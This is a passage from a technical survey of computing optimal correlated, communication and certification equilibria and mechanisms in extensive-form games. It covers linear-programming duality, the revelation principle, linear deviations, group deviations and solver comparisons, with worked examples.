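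Each player j also has a polytope of deviation plans, Y_j = {y ≥ 0, F_j y = f_j}. A plan in Y_j specifies both what the player reports and how they move, so it can combine lies with disobedience. Every other player follows the fixed plan of reporting honestly and obeying. The deviator's payoff xᵀA_j y thus contains only two unknown vectors, and the payoff from complying is b_jᵀx. The incentive constraint is again

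max over y in Y_j of xᵀA_j y ≤ b_jᵀx.

Replacing each maximum by its dual gives the full program:

maximise cᵀx subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0, and, for every player j, F_jᵀv_j ≥ A_jᵀx and f_jᵀv_j ≤ b_jᵀx.

The vector c contains the mediator's payoffs, which can be the players' total payoff or any other objective linear in x. Zhang and Sandholm include the subtraction of the payoff from complying in A_j, so the limit in their version is zero. With n players, the program's size is on the order of n × nodes × sequences.

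An EFCE needs a separate dual system for each recommendation. Here one system per player is enough, because the recommendation is a move in the tree and the player's information set already records it. A player who disobeys and then lies about it also keeps receiving recommendations, which an EFCE excludes, so the continuation values v_j must include what those recommendations are worth.

### When honest reporting loses nothing

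The program covers only equilibria in which players report their true information. This restriction loses no outcomes because, by the revelation principle, any other equilibrium can be converted into a truthful one with the same outcomes. The conversion works as if an assistant sat between each player and the mediator. The player tells the assistant the truth, and the assistant sends the mediator the message the player would originally have sent, then translates the mediator's reply into a recommended move.

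If reports need proof, the assistant could create a new way to cheat. Suppose a player at I′ falsely tells the assistant that they are at I. The assistant then sends a message that is available at I, which the player might have been unable to send from I′. The nested range condition rules this out. It requires that

if a player at I′ can report I, they can also send every other message available at I.

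The condition comes from Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986). It holds automatically for communication equilibria, where every message is always available, and for full certification, where nobody can report a false information set.

Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, works through one of their examples of what can go wrong. A person of type 1, 2 or 3 receives outcome P or Q, and every type prefers Q. Type 1 can report 1 or 2, type 2 can report 2 or 3, and type 3 can only report 3. A designer who wants to give Q to types 2 and 3 but not to type 1 can award it for reporting 3. Type 2 then lies by reporting 3, which type 1 cannot do, and everyone gets the intended outcome. If the rule instead had to reward type 2 for honestly reporting 2, type 1 would make the same report and also get Q. The nested range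 condition fails because type 1 can report 2 but cannot report 3, which type 2 can.

Suppose the three types are equally likely and the designer earns 1 for each intended outcome. Honest reporting requires type 1 to receive Q at least as often as type 2, and type 2 at least as often as type 3. The designer's expected payoff is therefore at most 2/3, compared with 1 under the rule that makes type 2 lie. In such cases the linear program finds the best equilibrium with honest reports, but an equilibrium with dishonest reports may be better.

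Researchers disagree about how often this matters in practice. Strausz thinks the condition arises naturally in many settings, while Singh and Wittman (2001) argue that it may be too restrictive. Strausz also repairs the example by letting the mechanism determine which evidence the person must present. Type 2 can then honestly claim to be type 2, and the mechanism requires the message "3" as proof, which type 1 cannot supply.

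### Players who can be silent but cannot lie

Full certification makes the enlarged tree much smaller. A player who has disobeyed can no longer pretend to have obeyed, because the next report would have to name an information set they have not reached. They can only stop reporting, and the mediator then stops giving them recommendations, as in an EFCE.

The mediator's record of a deviator therefore ends at an information set on the actual path of play, followed by the move it recommended there. If the tree has depth D and at most B moves at each decision, each node has at most B × D such records. The enlarged tree has at most

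(number of nodes) × B × D

positions, which is almost linear in the size of the game. For a game with 100,000 nodes, 20,000 sequences, three moves per decision and depth 12, this bound is 3.6 million, while nodes × sequences is 2 billion. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether communication equilibria also have a program that is smaller than quadratic.

### Mechanism design as the one-shot case

In mechanism design, players report private information and a designer's rule turns the reports into an outcome. This is a communication equilibrium in which each player's only move is a single report. If each of n players has T possible types and there are m outcomes, the game has Tⁿ × m leaves. For this case, Zhang and Sandholm's program reduces to the one that Conitzer and Sandholm used to compute the rule in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002).

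An example of theirs has two people and three outcomes. Person 1 is of type A or B, each with probability ½, and person 2 has only one type. Their payoffs are

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, type A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 1, type B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Let a₁, a₂, a₃ be the probabilities of the outcomes after report A, and b₁, b₂, b₃ those after report B. With continuation values v_A and v_B for the two types, the dual system is

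- v_A ≥ ½(a₁ + 2a₂) and v_A ≥ ½(b₁ + 2b₂)
- v_B ≥ ½(8a₁ + 2a₂) and v_B ≥ ½(8b₁ + 2b₂)
- v_A + v_B ≤ ½(a₁ + 2a₂) + ½(8b₁ + 2b₂).

The last line limits the two values to the payoff from honesty, and the first two lines require each value to be at least its share of that payoff. So both values equal their shares, and what remains is

a₁ + 2a₂ ≥ b₁ + 2b₂ and 8b₁ + 2b₂ ≥ 8a₁ + 2a₂.

These are Conitzer and Sandholm's constraints. They need no dual variables because each type makes only one decision, so there are no combinations of later moves to summarise.

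The designer would like outcome 3 for type A and outcome 1 for type B, which would give an average total payoff of 6. But type A would then report B and earn 1 instead of 0. The best rule without randomisation picks outcome 2 for A and outcome 1 for B, for a total of 5. If the rule may randomise, it can choose outcomes 2 and 3 with probability ½ each after report A. Type A now earns 1 from either report, and the total is

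½(½ × 2 + ½ × 4) + ½ × 8 = 5.5.

No rule does better. Adding half of (a₁ + 2a₂) − (b₁ + 2b₂), which type A's constraint makes nonnegative, to the total payoff gives

½(2a₁ + 4a₂ + 4a₃) + ½(7b₁ + 4b₃),

which is at most ½ × 4 + ½ × 7 = 5.5.

Randomisation also makes the best rule easier to find. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best deterministic rule is NP-complete even with two people, because every probability must be 0 or 1. The best randomised rule can be found by solving a linear program, although the program's size grows exponentially with the number of people.

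Conitzer (2006), in the dissertation chapter *Automated Mechanism Design*, applies the method to a divorcing couple who own a painting. Each of them values it at 100 with probability 0.2 and at 2 otherwise. Always giving the painting to the same person yields an expected total payoff of 21.6. The best randomised rule raises this to about 35. If only one of them reports the high value, the mediator gives that person the painting. If both do, the mediator burns it with probability 0.45. This threat discourages false reports, and it requires the mediator to compare the two reports.

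### Payments

Payments fit into the program without making it nonlinear. In the two-person example, let π_A and π_B be what person 1 pays after each report. Type A's constraint becomes

a₁ + 2a₂ − π_A ≥ b₁ + 2b₂ − π_B.

Charging 1 for report B and giving the money to person 2 removes type A's reason to lie. The designer can then choose outcome 3 for A and outcome 1 for B, and the total reaches 6.

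In a sequential game, the expected payment is the amount times the probability that the mediator pays it, which would be a product of two unknowns. Zhang and Sandholm avoid this by fixing two amounts, L and U, and letting the mediator choose between them at the end of the game. If x_L and x_U are the probabilities of reaching a given end of the game and paying L or U there, the expected payment is Lx_L + Ux_U, which is linear in both probabilities. The mediator can achieve any average payment between L and U by varying them. Chance selects one of the n players to receive n times the amount, which makes the tree about n times as large.

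If the mediator always learns whether players were honest and obedient, and U − L is at least as large as the range of payoffs in the game, payments can enforce any behaviour. The mediator must be able to commit to paying, since it would otherwise keep the money once the game is over. The linear formula also assumes that players care only about the average amount they receive. Conitzer and Sandholm consider the usual assumptions about money quite unrealistic, and their original method doesn't use payments.

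### Why the EFCE is harder

Zhang and Sandholm obtain the EFCE from the full-certification equilibrium by changing only the mediator's memory. When the mediator makes a recommendation, it remembers just the messages it has exchanged with the player it is addressing, so it has imperfect recall. They conclude that, among the equilibria they compare, this imperfect recall is what makes optimisation hard. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, restate this conclusion and give the first learning algorithms for communication and certification equilibria.

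The comparison supports this conclusion well because the players' options are the same in both equilibria. In each, a player who disobeys gets no further recommendations, and the dual replaces the maximum over deviations in the same way. Only the mediator's strategy set changes, from a polytope with flow equations to Ξ. In the card game, a forgetful mediator must give player 2 the same advice on a red card whatever player 1 holds, and the flow equations cannot express that requirement. In triangle-free games, however, the consistency constraints describe Ξ exactly, so forgetting does no harm there.

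A mediator that remembers solves a different problem, so the program is not a faster way to find an EFCE. Zhang and Sandholm argue that this is often the right problem to solve. A ride-sharing company that coordinates drivers has no reason to forget what one driver has reported when it advises another. If the company can observe some facts itself, such as the drivers' positions, only the mediator's information sets have to change. The EFCE remains the better model when the mediator must keep each player's information confidential from the others.

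### Welfare and running times

Zhang and Sandholm tested their programs with a commercial solver, four processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. They took the EFCE results from the earlier experiments with column generation and the correlation DAG. Each entry below gives the highest total payoff and the time needed to find it:

| Game | Leaves | EFCE | Full certification | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
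| Battleship, 2 × 2 board, 2 rounds | 1,072 | −0.525 (0.17 s) | −0.525 (0.06 s) | −0.750 (3.8 s) |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 board, 3 rounds | 191,916 | −0.375 (1 min 55 s) | −0.375 (23 s) | out of memory |
| Sheriff, 2 rounds | 396 | 9.078 (0.04 s) | 10.000 (0.08 s) | 0.820 (0.85 s) |
| Sheriff, 3 rounds | 2,376 | 10.000 (0.65 s) | 10.000 (0.46 s) | 0.820 (1 min 13 s) |
| Ride-sharing, first map, 3 steps | 4,356 | 9.367 (12 min 31 s) | 9.622 (0.16 s) | 9.592 (3 min 9 s) |
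| Ride-sharing, first map, 4 steps | 229,888 | out of memory | 10.500 (2.3 s) | out of memory |
| Ride-sharing, second map, 3 steps | 4,096 | 10.791 (6 min 35 s) | 11.485 (0.19 s) | 11.464 (7 min 43 s) |

Full certification helps most in the ride-sharing games, where chance moves that not every player sees make the EFCE hard to compute. On the first map with three steps, computing the equilibrium with full certification is more than 4,000 times faster than computing the EFCE, and total payoff is higher because the mediator can pass information from one driver to the other. Battleship and Sheriff have no chance moves, so the EFCE already has a short linear program and the computation times are closer.

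Communication equilibria are often the slowest to compute, although they have a polynomial-time algorithm and the EFCE in general does not. The enlarged tree used to compute them grows roughly with the square of the game's size, and it exhausted the memory in the two largest games in the table.

In the Battleship and Sheriff games whose payoffs Zhang and Sandholm plotted, all communication equilibria give the players the same payoffs, and these are the worst that any EFCE gives them. The payoffs in Sheriff are low for the same reason the sale fails in the accept-or-refuse game. A Smuggler who has loaded too many items can report the recommended number and still receive the password.

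Payments can make up for the missing proof, but only if the mediator finds out who lied. In these tests, the mediator learns whether each player was honest before it pays. In the two-round Sheriff game, payments raise the highest total payoff, net of the payments, from 10 to 42 under full certification and from 0.82 to 42 under communication.

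## Wider classes of deviation

The incentive constraints for correlated play assume that a deviator stops complying at one trigger and ignores the mediator from then on. A more resourceful player could change their behaviour in one part of the game according to the mediator's advice for another part. To cover such cases, we describe a deviation as a function φ that takes the whole plan y recommended to a player and returns the plan φ(y) that the player follows instead. For a class Φ of such functions, the incentive constraint is

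max over φ in Φ of E[payoff from φ(y)] ≤ E[payoff from y],

where E is the average over the mediator's lottery.

### From constant to arbitrary functions

| Deviations | New plan φ(y) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same plan for every y | NFCCE |
| Trigger | y, with a fixed continuation after one recommendation | EFCE |
| Linear | My, for a fixed matrix M | linear correlated equilibrium |
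| Polynomial | polynomials of low degree in the entries of y | depends on the degree |
| Arbitrary | any plan, chosen separately for each pure plan y | ordinary correlated equilibrium |

The constraint becomes stricter and the set of equilibria shrinks as you go down the table. Every function of zeros and ones can be written as a polynomial of high enough degree, so polynomial deviations range from linear to arbitrary as the allowed degree increases.

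The job-application game shows what a linear deviation can add. An applicant is strong or weak with equal probability and sends letter X or Y. If accepted, a strong applicant earns 4 and a weak one 6. In the EFCE where the applicant's expected payoff is 3.5, the mediator tosses a coin to choose the strong applicant's letter and tells the company to accept only that letter. A separate coin toss determines the weak applicant's letter, so a weak applicant's own recommendation doesn't reveal which letter the company will accept. But a weak applicant who knew the strong applicant's letter could copy it and always be accepted, which would raise the expected payoff from 3.5 to ½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 5.

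Let p be the probability that the applicant's plan sends X when the applicant is strong, and q the probability when the applicant is weak. The deviation maps (p, q) to (p, p). This map is linear, but the deviation is not a trigger deviation. *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* uses this example to prove that some EFCEs are not linear correlated equilibria.

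### Which matrices are admissible

A matrix M is admissible if My is a realisation plan for every realisation plan y. This requirement contains a maximum or minimum over all plans, which duality can remove.

The applicant's plans form the square 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, 0 ≤ q ≤ 1. Suppose the deviation changes the weak applicant's probability of sending X to α + βp + γq. This number must lie between 0 and 1 at every point of the square. The upper limit requires

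max over p and q of βp + γq ≤ 1 − α.

The dual of the maximisation is to minimise v₁ + v₂ subject to v₁ ≥ β, v₂ ≥ γ and v₁, v₂ ≥ 0. The upper limit therefore holds if and only if some v₁ and v₂ satisfy

- v₁ ≥ β, v₂ ≥ γ, v₁ ≥ 0, v₂ ≥ 0
- α + v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1.

In the same way, the lower limit holds if and only if some u₁ and u₂ satisfy

- u₁ ≥ −β, u₂ ≥ −γ, u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0
- α − u₁ − u₂ ≥ 0.

Copying the strong applicant's letter means α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0, which passes with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 0). The function ½p + ¾q fails because v₁ + v₂ would have to be at least 1.25, which is also the "probability" the function would give if the plan sent X in both cases.

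Without the extra variables, we would need an upper and a lower limit at each of the four corners of the square. These eight inequalities describe an octahedron of admissible triples (α, β, γ), whose six corners are the functions 0, 1, p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q. So a pure linear deviation either sends a fixed letter or copies or reverses one recommendation. If a player has k separate two-way decisions instead of two, each entry of the new plan needs 2ᵏ⁺¹ inequalities, none of them redundant, but the extra variables reduce this to 4k + 2. For k = 10, the number falls from 2,048 to 42.

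The same step works for any polytope of the form Cy ≤ d. As Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, show, the function Gy + h maps the polytope into itself exactly when some matrix Λ without negative entries satisfies

ΛC = CG and Λd + Ch ≤ d.

Each row of Λ contains the dual variables for one of the inequalities that the new point has to satisfy.

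For realisation plans, we can simplify the description further by assuming M ≥ 0. Each row m of M must satisfy mᵀy ≥ 0 for every y in Y. By duality, this holds exactly when some w satisfies Fᵀw ≤ m and fᵀw ≥ 0. We can then subtract Fᵀw from the row and add fᵀw to its entry for the empty sequence. The new row has no negative entries, and its product with every plan y is still mᵀy because Fy = f and y_∅ = 1.

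It remains to ensure that My obeys the flow equations, so that FMy = f whenever Fy = f. This is true exactly when FM is a combination of the rows of F with the right constants. The linear deviations are therefore the matrices M for which some W satisfies

M ≥ 0, FM = WF, Wf = f.

For a player with 13 two-way decisions, and therefore 27 sequences, this system has 729 sign conditions, 392 equations and 196 auxiliary variables in W. The 2023 paper on linear-swap regret first proved that a description of polynomial size exists. Its proof works upward from the end of the player's decision tree and gives essentially these equations, with the added convention that some columns of M are zero.

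### The best linear deviation

In a two-player game, the expected payoff from deviating is linear in M. Let ρ be a sequence that the mediator recommends and σ a sequence that the deviator plays. Define

K(σ,ρ) = the sum over τ of A(σ,τ)ξ(ρ,τ).

This is the same expression as in the dual system for a trigger, with row ρ of the correlation plan representing what the deviator knows. The best linear deviation solves the linear program

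maximise the sum over σ and ρ of M(σ,ρ)K(σ,ρ)

subject to the conditions on M and W. The identity matrix represents obedience, so the payoff from complying is the sum of the diagonal entries K(σ,σ).

For an EFCE, ξ needs entries only for relevant pairs of sequences. Here the deviator may use advice for a branch that play has not taken, so ξ needs an entry for every pair. The table still has polynomial size, but von Stengel and Forges' method of drawing recommendations move by move guarantees only the entries for relevant pairs.

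Taking the dual of the linear program gives the incentive constraint. The continuation values in this constraint are easier to interpret once we know what behaviour a matrix M describes.

### A player who questions the mediator

*Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2024) describes a deviator who can question a mediator who knows the recommended plan. At each decision, the deviator can either move or ask what the mediator recommends at some information set. The questions must follow a possible path through the deviator's own decisions, so after hearing a recommendation, the deviator can next ask only about an information set that could follow it. Nothing else limits the number or timing of the questions, and the path need not match the real play.

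The theorem is that these strategies produce exactly the linear deviations. To see that each strategy produces a linear deviation, let M(σ,ρ) be the probability that the deviator completes σ after hearing ρ, provided the mediator's answers follow ρ. Against a recommended plan y, the deviator then plays σ with probability Σ_ρ M(σ,ρ)y_ρ, which is the entry of My for σ. For the converse, Zhang and colleagues rewrite any linear deviation as a nonnegative matrix and recover from it the probability of asking each question.

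The continuation value u(J,ρ) now depends on the information set J that the deviator has really reached and the sequence ρ that they have heard. The dual system is

- Moving: u(J,ρ) ≥ K(σ,ρ) + the sum of u(J′,ρ) over the information sets J′ that can come next, for each move at J, where σ is the sequence that the move completes.
- Asking: u(J,ρ) ≥ the sum of u(J,ρa) over all moves a at I, for each information set I that can come next after ρ.
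- Limit: K(∅,∅) + the sum of u(J,∅) over the player's first information sets ≤ the sum of K(σ,σ) over all σ.

The asking inequality sums over the possible answers because each value already includes the probability of that answer. In the job-application game, a weak applicant can ask about the strong applicant's letter. Each of the two answers is worth ½ × ½ × 6 = 1.5, so the value at the weak applicant's decision is 3. A strong applicant can get 2. The total of 5 exceeds the 3.5 from complying, so the lottery fails the test. For a player with 13 two-way decisions, the system has 351 continuation values, 702 inequalities for moving and 169 for asking.

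Being able to choose when to ask for advice can help a deviator. In a communication equilibrium, the deviator must ask exactly one question at each decision. Zhang and colleagues give a game in which a player moves first and then enters one of two guessing games at random. Advice for one unused branch reveals the answer to the first guessing game, and advice for another reveals the answer to the second. A player who can wait to ask until they know which game they face always guesses correctly, but one who must ask before the first move doesn't know which question to ask. In another of their games, the player profits by asking early, because the advice for a later decision reveals the best move now. If every decision offers a real choice, timed and untimed questions give the same deviations only if the player never makes two decisions in one play.

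The mediator in the previous section could also use one player's reports when advising another. Here the advice to each player depends only on the lottery, so the set of possible lotteries remains as complicated as before.

A deviator also has no need to randomise, because the corners of the set of linear deviations are the deterministic strategies for asking questions and moving. These strategies map pure plans to pure plans, which is a special property of sequential games. Zhang and colleagues describe a trapezoid for which some corner of the set of linear self-maps sends a corner of the trapezoid to a point in the interior of one of its sides.

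### Why arbitrary transformations resist

A deviator who follows one path of questions cannot combine advice from two separate branches. The 2023 paper gives an example, found by computer search, in which this restriction matters. Player 1 has two separate decisions, with moves A₁ and A₂ at one and B₁ and B₂ at the other. Under the mediator's lottery, player 1 earns 20.2 on average by obeying, and no linear deviation earns more. But player 1 can earn 30.3 by playing A₁ and B₁ unless the mediator recommends both A₂ and B₂. (The paper states the gain as 50.5, which is the total over the five equally likely outcomes. The expected gain is a fifth of that, or 10.1.)

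Let a be 1 if the mediator recommends A₁ and 0 otherwise, and define b in the same way for B₁. The deviation replaces both a and b by a + b − ab. Because of the product ab, calculating the payoff requires the joint probability of both recommendations to player 1 and a recommendation to player 2, which ξ does not contain. Testing admissibility now means checking whether a quadratic function stays between 0 and 1 on all pure plans, so we have to minimise and maximise it over vectors of zeros and ones. That problem is NP-hard and is not a linear program, so linear programming duality does not apply.

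For arbitrary functions, admissibility is easy to check, but the number of unknowns grows very quickly. The deviator picks a separate plan for every pure plan that the mediator might recommend. With two binary decisions, there are 4⁴ = 256 functions from pure plans to pure plans, of which 36 are linear. With three, there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, of which 512 are linear. We could dualise the choice of reply to each recommended plan, but we would still need one dual system for every pure plan.

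### Finding one equilibrium and finding the best

The 2023 paper proves that finding a linear correlated equilibrium that maximises total payoff is NP-hard, even though the incentive constraint is short. The proof uses the same games, built from Boolean formulas, as the proof for the EFCE. The players in those games have the same payoff, so the argument covers every class of deviation in the table.

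Finding some linear correlated equilibrium is easier. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that finds one exactly. Farina and Pipis set up a zero-sum game in which a correlator picks a lottery over combinations of pure plans and a deviator picks an admissible matrix for every player. The correlator has too many options to list, and even finding its best reply to given matrices is NP-hard. To prove this hardness, they let the players of a Boolean formula game opt out for a payoff of 0. If the deviator's matrices replace every plan of both players with opting out, the correlator's best reply is the lottery with the highest total payoff.

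The algorithm needs only a reply that leaves the deviator with no gain. Every admissible matrix M has a plan y with My = y, and a linear program can find it. For the matrix that copies the strong applicant's letter, any plan with p = q works. If each player independently follows such a plan, the deviations change nothing. The algorithm collects these replies, each reduced to a combination of pure plans, until some mixture of them leaves no admissible matrix profitable. The final lottery contains at most N combinations, where N is the sum of the squares of each player's number of sequences. The running time is polynomial, but its degree is so high that Farina and Pipis ask for a more practical method.

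This argument also depends on linearity. Finding an exact fixed point of a nonlinear deviation may be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. In 2024, Farina and Pipis left open whether exact equilibria for polynomial deviations can be computed efficiently, although learning algorithms already existed for low-degree deviations. For arbitrary deviations, the known algorithms take polynomial time for any fixed accuracy, but the exponent grows as the accuracy improves.

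Players can also approach a linear correlated equilibrium through repeated play. In a November 2026 paper, Pollatos and Marchesi consider the single linear deviation that, in hindsight, would have gained a player the most if applied to all T rounds. Its average gain equals the largest gain from any linear deviation against the observed frequencies of play. The compact description also works for every bounded polytope given by a list of inequalities, with nonnegative matrices as the unknowns. If all players use the paper's learning rule, this average gain in a sequential game falls in proportion to (log T)/T, whereas earlier efficient methods guaranteed only 1/√T. For general polytopes, the new rate is T^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

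### Deviations by groups

All the classes above involve a single player deviating alone. In *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) let groups of players deviate together in one-shot games. For a joint lottery over the players' actions, they take the largest average gain that the members of any permitted group could get by switching to a fixed joint action.

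A lottery with no profitable group deviation may not exist, so Liu and colleagues look for the lottery that makes the largest gain from any such deviation as small as possible. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. The best lottery tosses a fair coin to decide who defects. Each player could then gain 0.1 by always defecting, and the pair could gain 0.1 each on average by always cooperating. No lottery does better, because the average of the two players' gains from defecting plus the pair's average gain from cooperating is at least 0.2, so the largest gain is at least 0.1.

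The average gain is linear in the lottery's probabilities, so the problem is a linear program, but the program's size grows exponentially with the number of players. Shortening the list of groups does not remove this difficulty, since Liu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even to approximate closely when only single players may deviate. In that case there are few incentive constraints, and the obstacle is the number of joint actions in the lottery. Their algorithm is exponential only in the treewidth of a graph that links players whose actions jointly affect someone's payoff. This exponential dependence on treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree, is unavoidable under a standard complexity assumption.

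The choice of the average also matters for convexity. The older concept of a strong equilibrium rules out a group deviation only if every member gains from it. The constraint then requires at least one member not to gain, which gives a union of regions, one for each member, that is generally not convex. Liu and colleagues show that minimising the largest gain from a group deviation, measured by the member who gains least, is intractable even in small games.

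In a game tree, the members of a group would also have different information. If they could agree on a joint lottery before play but not communicate during it, they would face the same NP-hard problem as the two-player teams in the bridge and poker experiments. The deviators' side of the constraint would then no longer have a short description either.

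## Solving the linear program or keeping the maximum

Backward induction finds the best deviation from any fixed strategy in one pass through the game tree. An algorithm can therefore write out the dual system in full, or keep the maximum and evaluate it again for each strategy it tries. There are four main approaches:

| Approach | Held in memory | Work in one step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dual system | all inequalities and the solver's working matrices | solving a large system of equations | the best strategy, exactly |
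| Adding violated inequalities | the inequalities found so far | a smaller linear program and one pass through the tree | the best strategy, exactly, but perhaps after very many steps |
| Zero-sum play against a deviator | the current plans and their averages | one pass through the tree and an update of x | an approximation that improves with time |
| Ellipsoid Against Hope | an ellipsoid and the lotteries found so far | one reply to a proposed set of deviations | one exact equilibrium, with no choice of which |

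### Handing everything to a solver

General-purpose software solves linear programs with the simplex method or with an interior-point method (also called a barrier method), which approaches the optimum through the inside of the feasible region. Both methods repeatedly solve systems of linear equations by factorising a matrix, which means writing it as a product of simpler ones. The factors can have many more nonzero entries than the original matrix, so a program that fits in memory may still be too large to solve. If the solver succeeds, the designer gets an optimum that is exact apart from rounding, and multipliers that can be used to prove it is optimal.

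Sometimes the linear program can be made smaller. *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (2020) factorises the payoff matrix first, which lets it apply the commercial solver Gurobi to endgames that the poker program Libratus had faced against human professionals.

### Adding inequalities only when they fail

Constraint generation starts without any incentive constraints. It solves the program for x, then runs backward induction against x to find the best deviation y*. If y* earns more than bᵀx, the algorithm adds the inequality xᵀAy* ≤ bᵀx and solves again. Otherwise it stops. The final x satisfies every incentive constraint and is optimal under the ones added so far, so it is also optimal under all of them.

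Suppose the designer in the signal game wants A to accompany the number 1 and B to accompany 2 as often as possible, so the objective is x_A1 + x_B2. The limit is 4, as before.

1. Without incentive constraints, the solver may return x = (1, 0, 0, 0). Entering and always guessing 1 earns 6, so the algorithm adds 6x_A1 + 6x_B1 ≤ 4.
2. The solver may now return (2/3, 0, 0, 1/3), which still has an objective value of 1. Guessing 1 after A and 2 after B earns 6, so the algorithm adds 6x_A1 + 6x_B2 ≤ 4.
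3. The next solution is (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0), with a value of 2/3. The best deviation earns exactly 4, and the algorithm stops.

Two of the five inequalities were enough. The designer could also have stopped earlier, knowing from backward induction exactly how much a deviator could gain.

Each round adds a new pure plan, so the procedure always ends, but it may take exponentially many rounds. The ellipsoid method, which Koller and Megiddo used for zero-sum games in 1992, avoids this. It maintains an ellipsoid that must contain a solution if one exists. If the centre violates a constraint, that constraint rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. With n variables, each step reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2n+2)), or about 0.5 percent for n = 100. The number of steps depends on the number of variables and the length of the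 coefficients, but not on the number of inequalities.

Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved in the 1980s that, for a polytope whose coefficients are not too long, a polynomial-time algorithm for separation (finding a violated constraint) gives one for optimisation, and vice versa. Backward induction solves the separation problem for the incentive constraints. If X also has a polynomial-time separation algorithm, the designer's whole problem can be solved in polynomial time, even without the dual system.

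Maximising a linear function over Ξ, the set of correlation plans, is NP-hard in games with chance moves. By the equivalence between maximising and separating, separating over Ξ is also NP-hard, so adding its missing inequalities one at a time does not avoid this difficulty in general.

In practice, the ellipsoid method is too slow and needs too much memory. For a program with n variables, it has to store an n-by-n matrix, which means 15 trillion entries for 3.89 million variables.

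### A mediator against a deviator

The largest gain from deviating,

g(x) = max over y in Y of xᵀAy − bᵀx,

is a convex function of x. If y* is a best deviation from x, the vector Ay* − b is a subgradient of g at x, which means that it gives the slope of a linear function that equals g at x and never exceeds it elsewhere. Subgradient descent moves x a short distance in the opposite direction and then projects the result onto X, that is, replaces it with the nearest point of X.

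In the signal game, the strategy (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) failed because always guessing 1 earned 4.2. The subgradient there is (6, 0, 6, 0) − (4, 4, 4, 4) = (2, −4, 2, −4). A step of length 0.01 gives (0.38, 0.14, 0.28, 0.24), whose entries add up to 1.04, so the projection subtracts 0.01 from each. The best deviation against the new strategy, (0.37, 0.13, 0.27, 0.23), earns only 3.84.

For correlated play, the projection is the computationally demanding step. Farina and colleagues know of no efficient way to project onto Ξ, even in two-player games without chance moves. They instead cycle through projections onto the equations for player 1, the equations for player 2 and the set of vectors with no negative entries. The intermediate plans can violate the consistency constraints, and there is no known bound on how fast the method converges.

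They compared it with Gurobi in 2019, on Battleship games and a machine with 64 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Accuracy here is the largest violation of any constraint:

| Entries in ξ | Accuracy | Gurobi | Subgradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,241 | 0.001 | 2 s | 3 s |
| 3.89 million | 0.1 | 3 min 6 s | 8 s |
| 3.89 million | 0.01 | 3 min 17 s | 34 s |
| 3.89 million | 0.001 | 3 min 24 s | 52 s |
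| 111 million | any of these | out of memory | not reached in 6 h |

Gurobi spent most of its time preparing the program and then converged quickly. Going from an accuracy of 0.1 to 0.001 took Gurobi another 18 seconds and subgradient descent another 44, so Gurobi would be the better choice if high precision were needed. In the largest game, one step of subgradient descent took about an hour, mainly because of the projections.

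Regret minimisation removes the projection. Its best-known version for sequential games is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). At each information set, CFR records how much more each move would have earned in total than the mixture played, and plays the moves in proportion to their positive totals. If both sides of a zero-sum game do this for T rounds, their average plans are within (R₁ + R₂)/T of equilibrium, where R₁ and R₂ are the two sides' total regrets. Total regret grows at most in proportion to √T, so reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. By this bound, one more decimal digit of accuracy can take 100 times as many rounds.

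CFR needs a set that can be built by dividing probabilities, as the flow equations do. Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, built Ξ this way for two-player games without chance moves, using a filling order like the one later used for triangle-free games. A small regret minimiser controls each division, and the sums require no decision. Every resulting plan satisfies the consistency constraints, and each step takes time proportional to the number of entries in ξ. On a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, Gurobi could solve only the game with 3.89 million entries, while the new algorithm also handled games with 26.4 million and 111 million entries and never needed more than two gigabytes.

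### Adding an objective with a multiplier

Driving the largest gain to zero produces some equilibrium, but a designer usually wants the best one. In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty for profitable deviations from the designer's objective:

maximise cᵀx − λ × the sum over players j of (max over y in Y_j of xᵀA_j y − b_jᵀx).

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of gain. Complying is one of the plans in Y_j, so neither a player's gain nor the penalty can be negative.

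The multiplier λ must be large enough to enforce the constraint. In the signal game with the objective x_A1 + x_B2, the best strategy without a profitable deviation has a value of 2/3. Always matching the signal to the number has a value of 1 but lets a deviator gain 6 − 4 = 2. If λ = 0.1, the penalised value of this strategy is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the designer would choose it and violate the constraint. If λ = 0.2, its penalised value falls to 0.6, and the strategy without a profitable deviation is better. The critical multiplier is 1/6. Zhang and colleagues prove that every such problem has a finite critical multiplier, above which the penalised problem has exactly the same solutions as the original.

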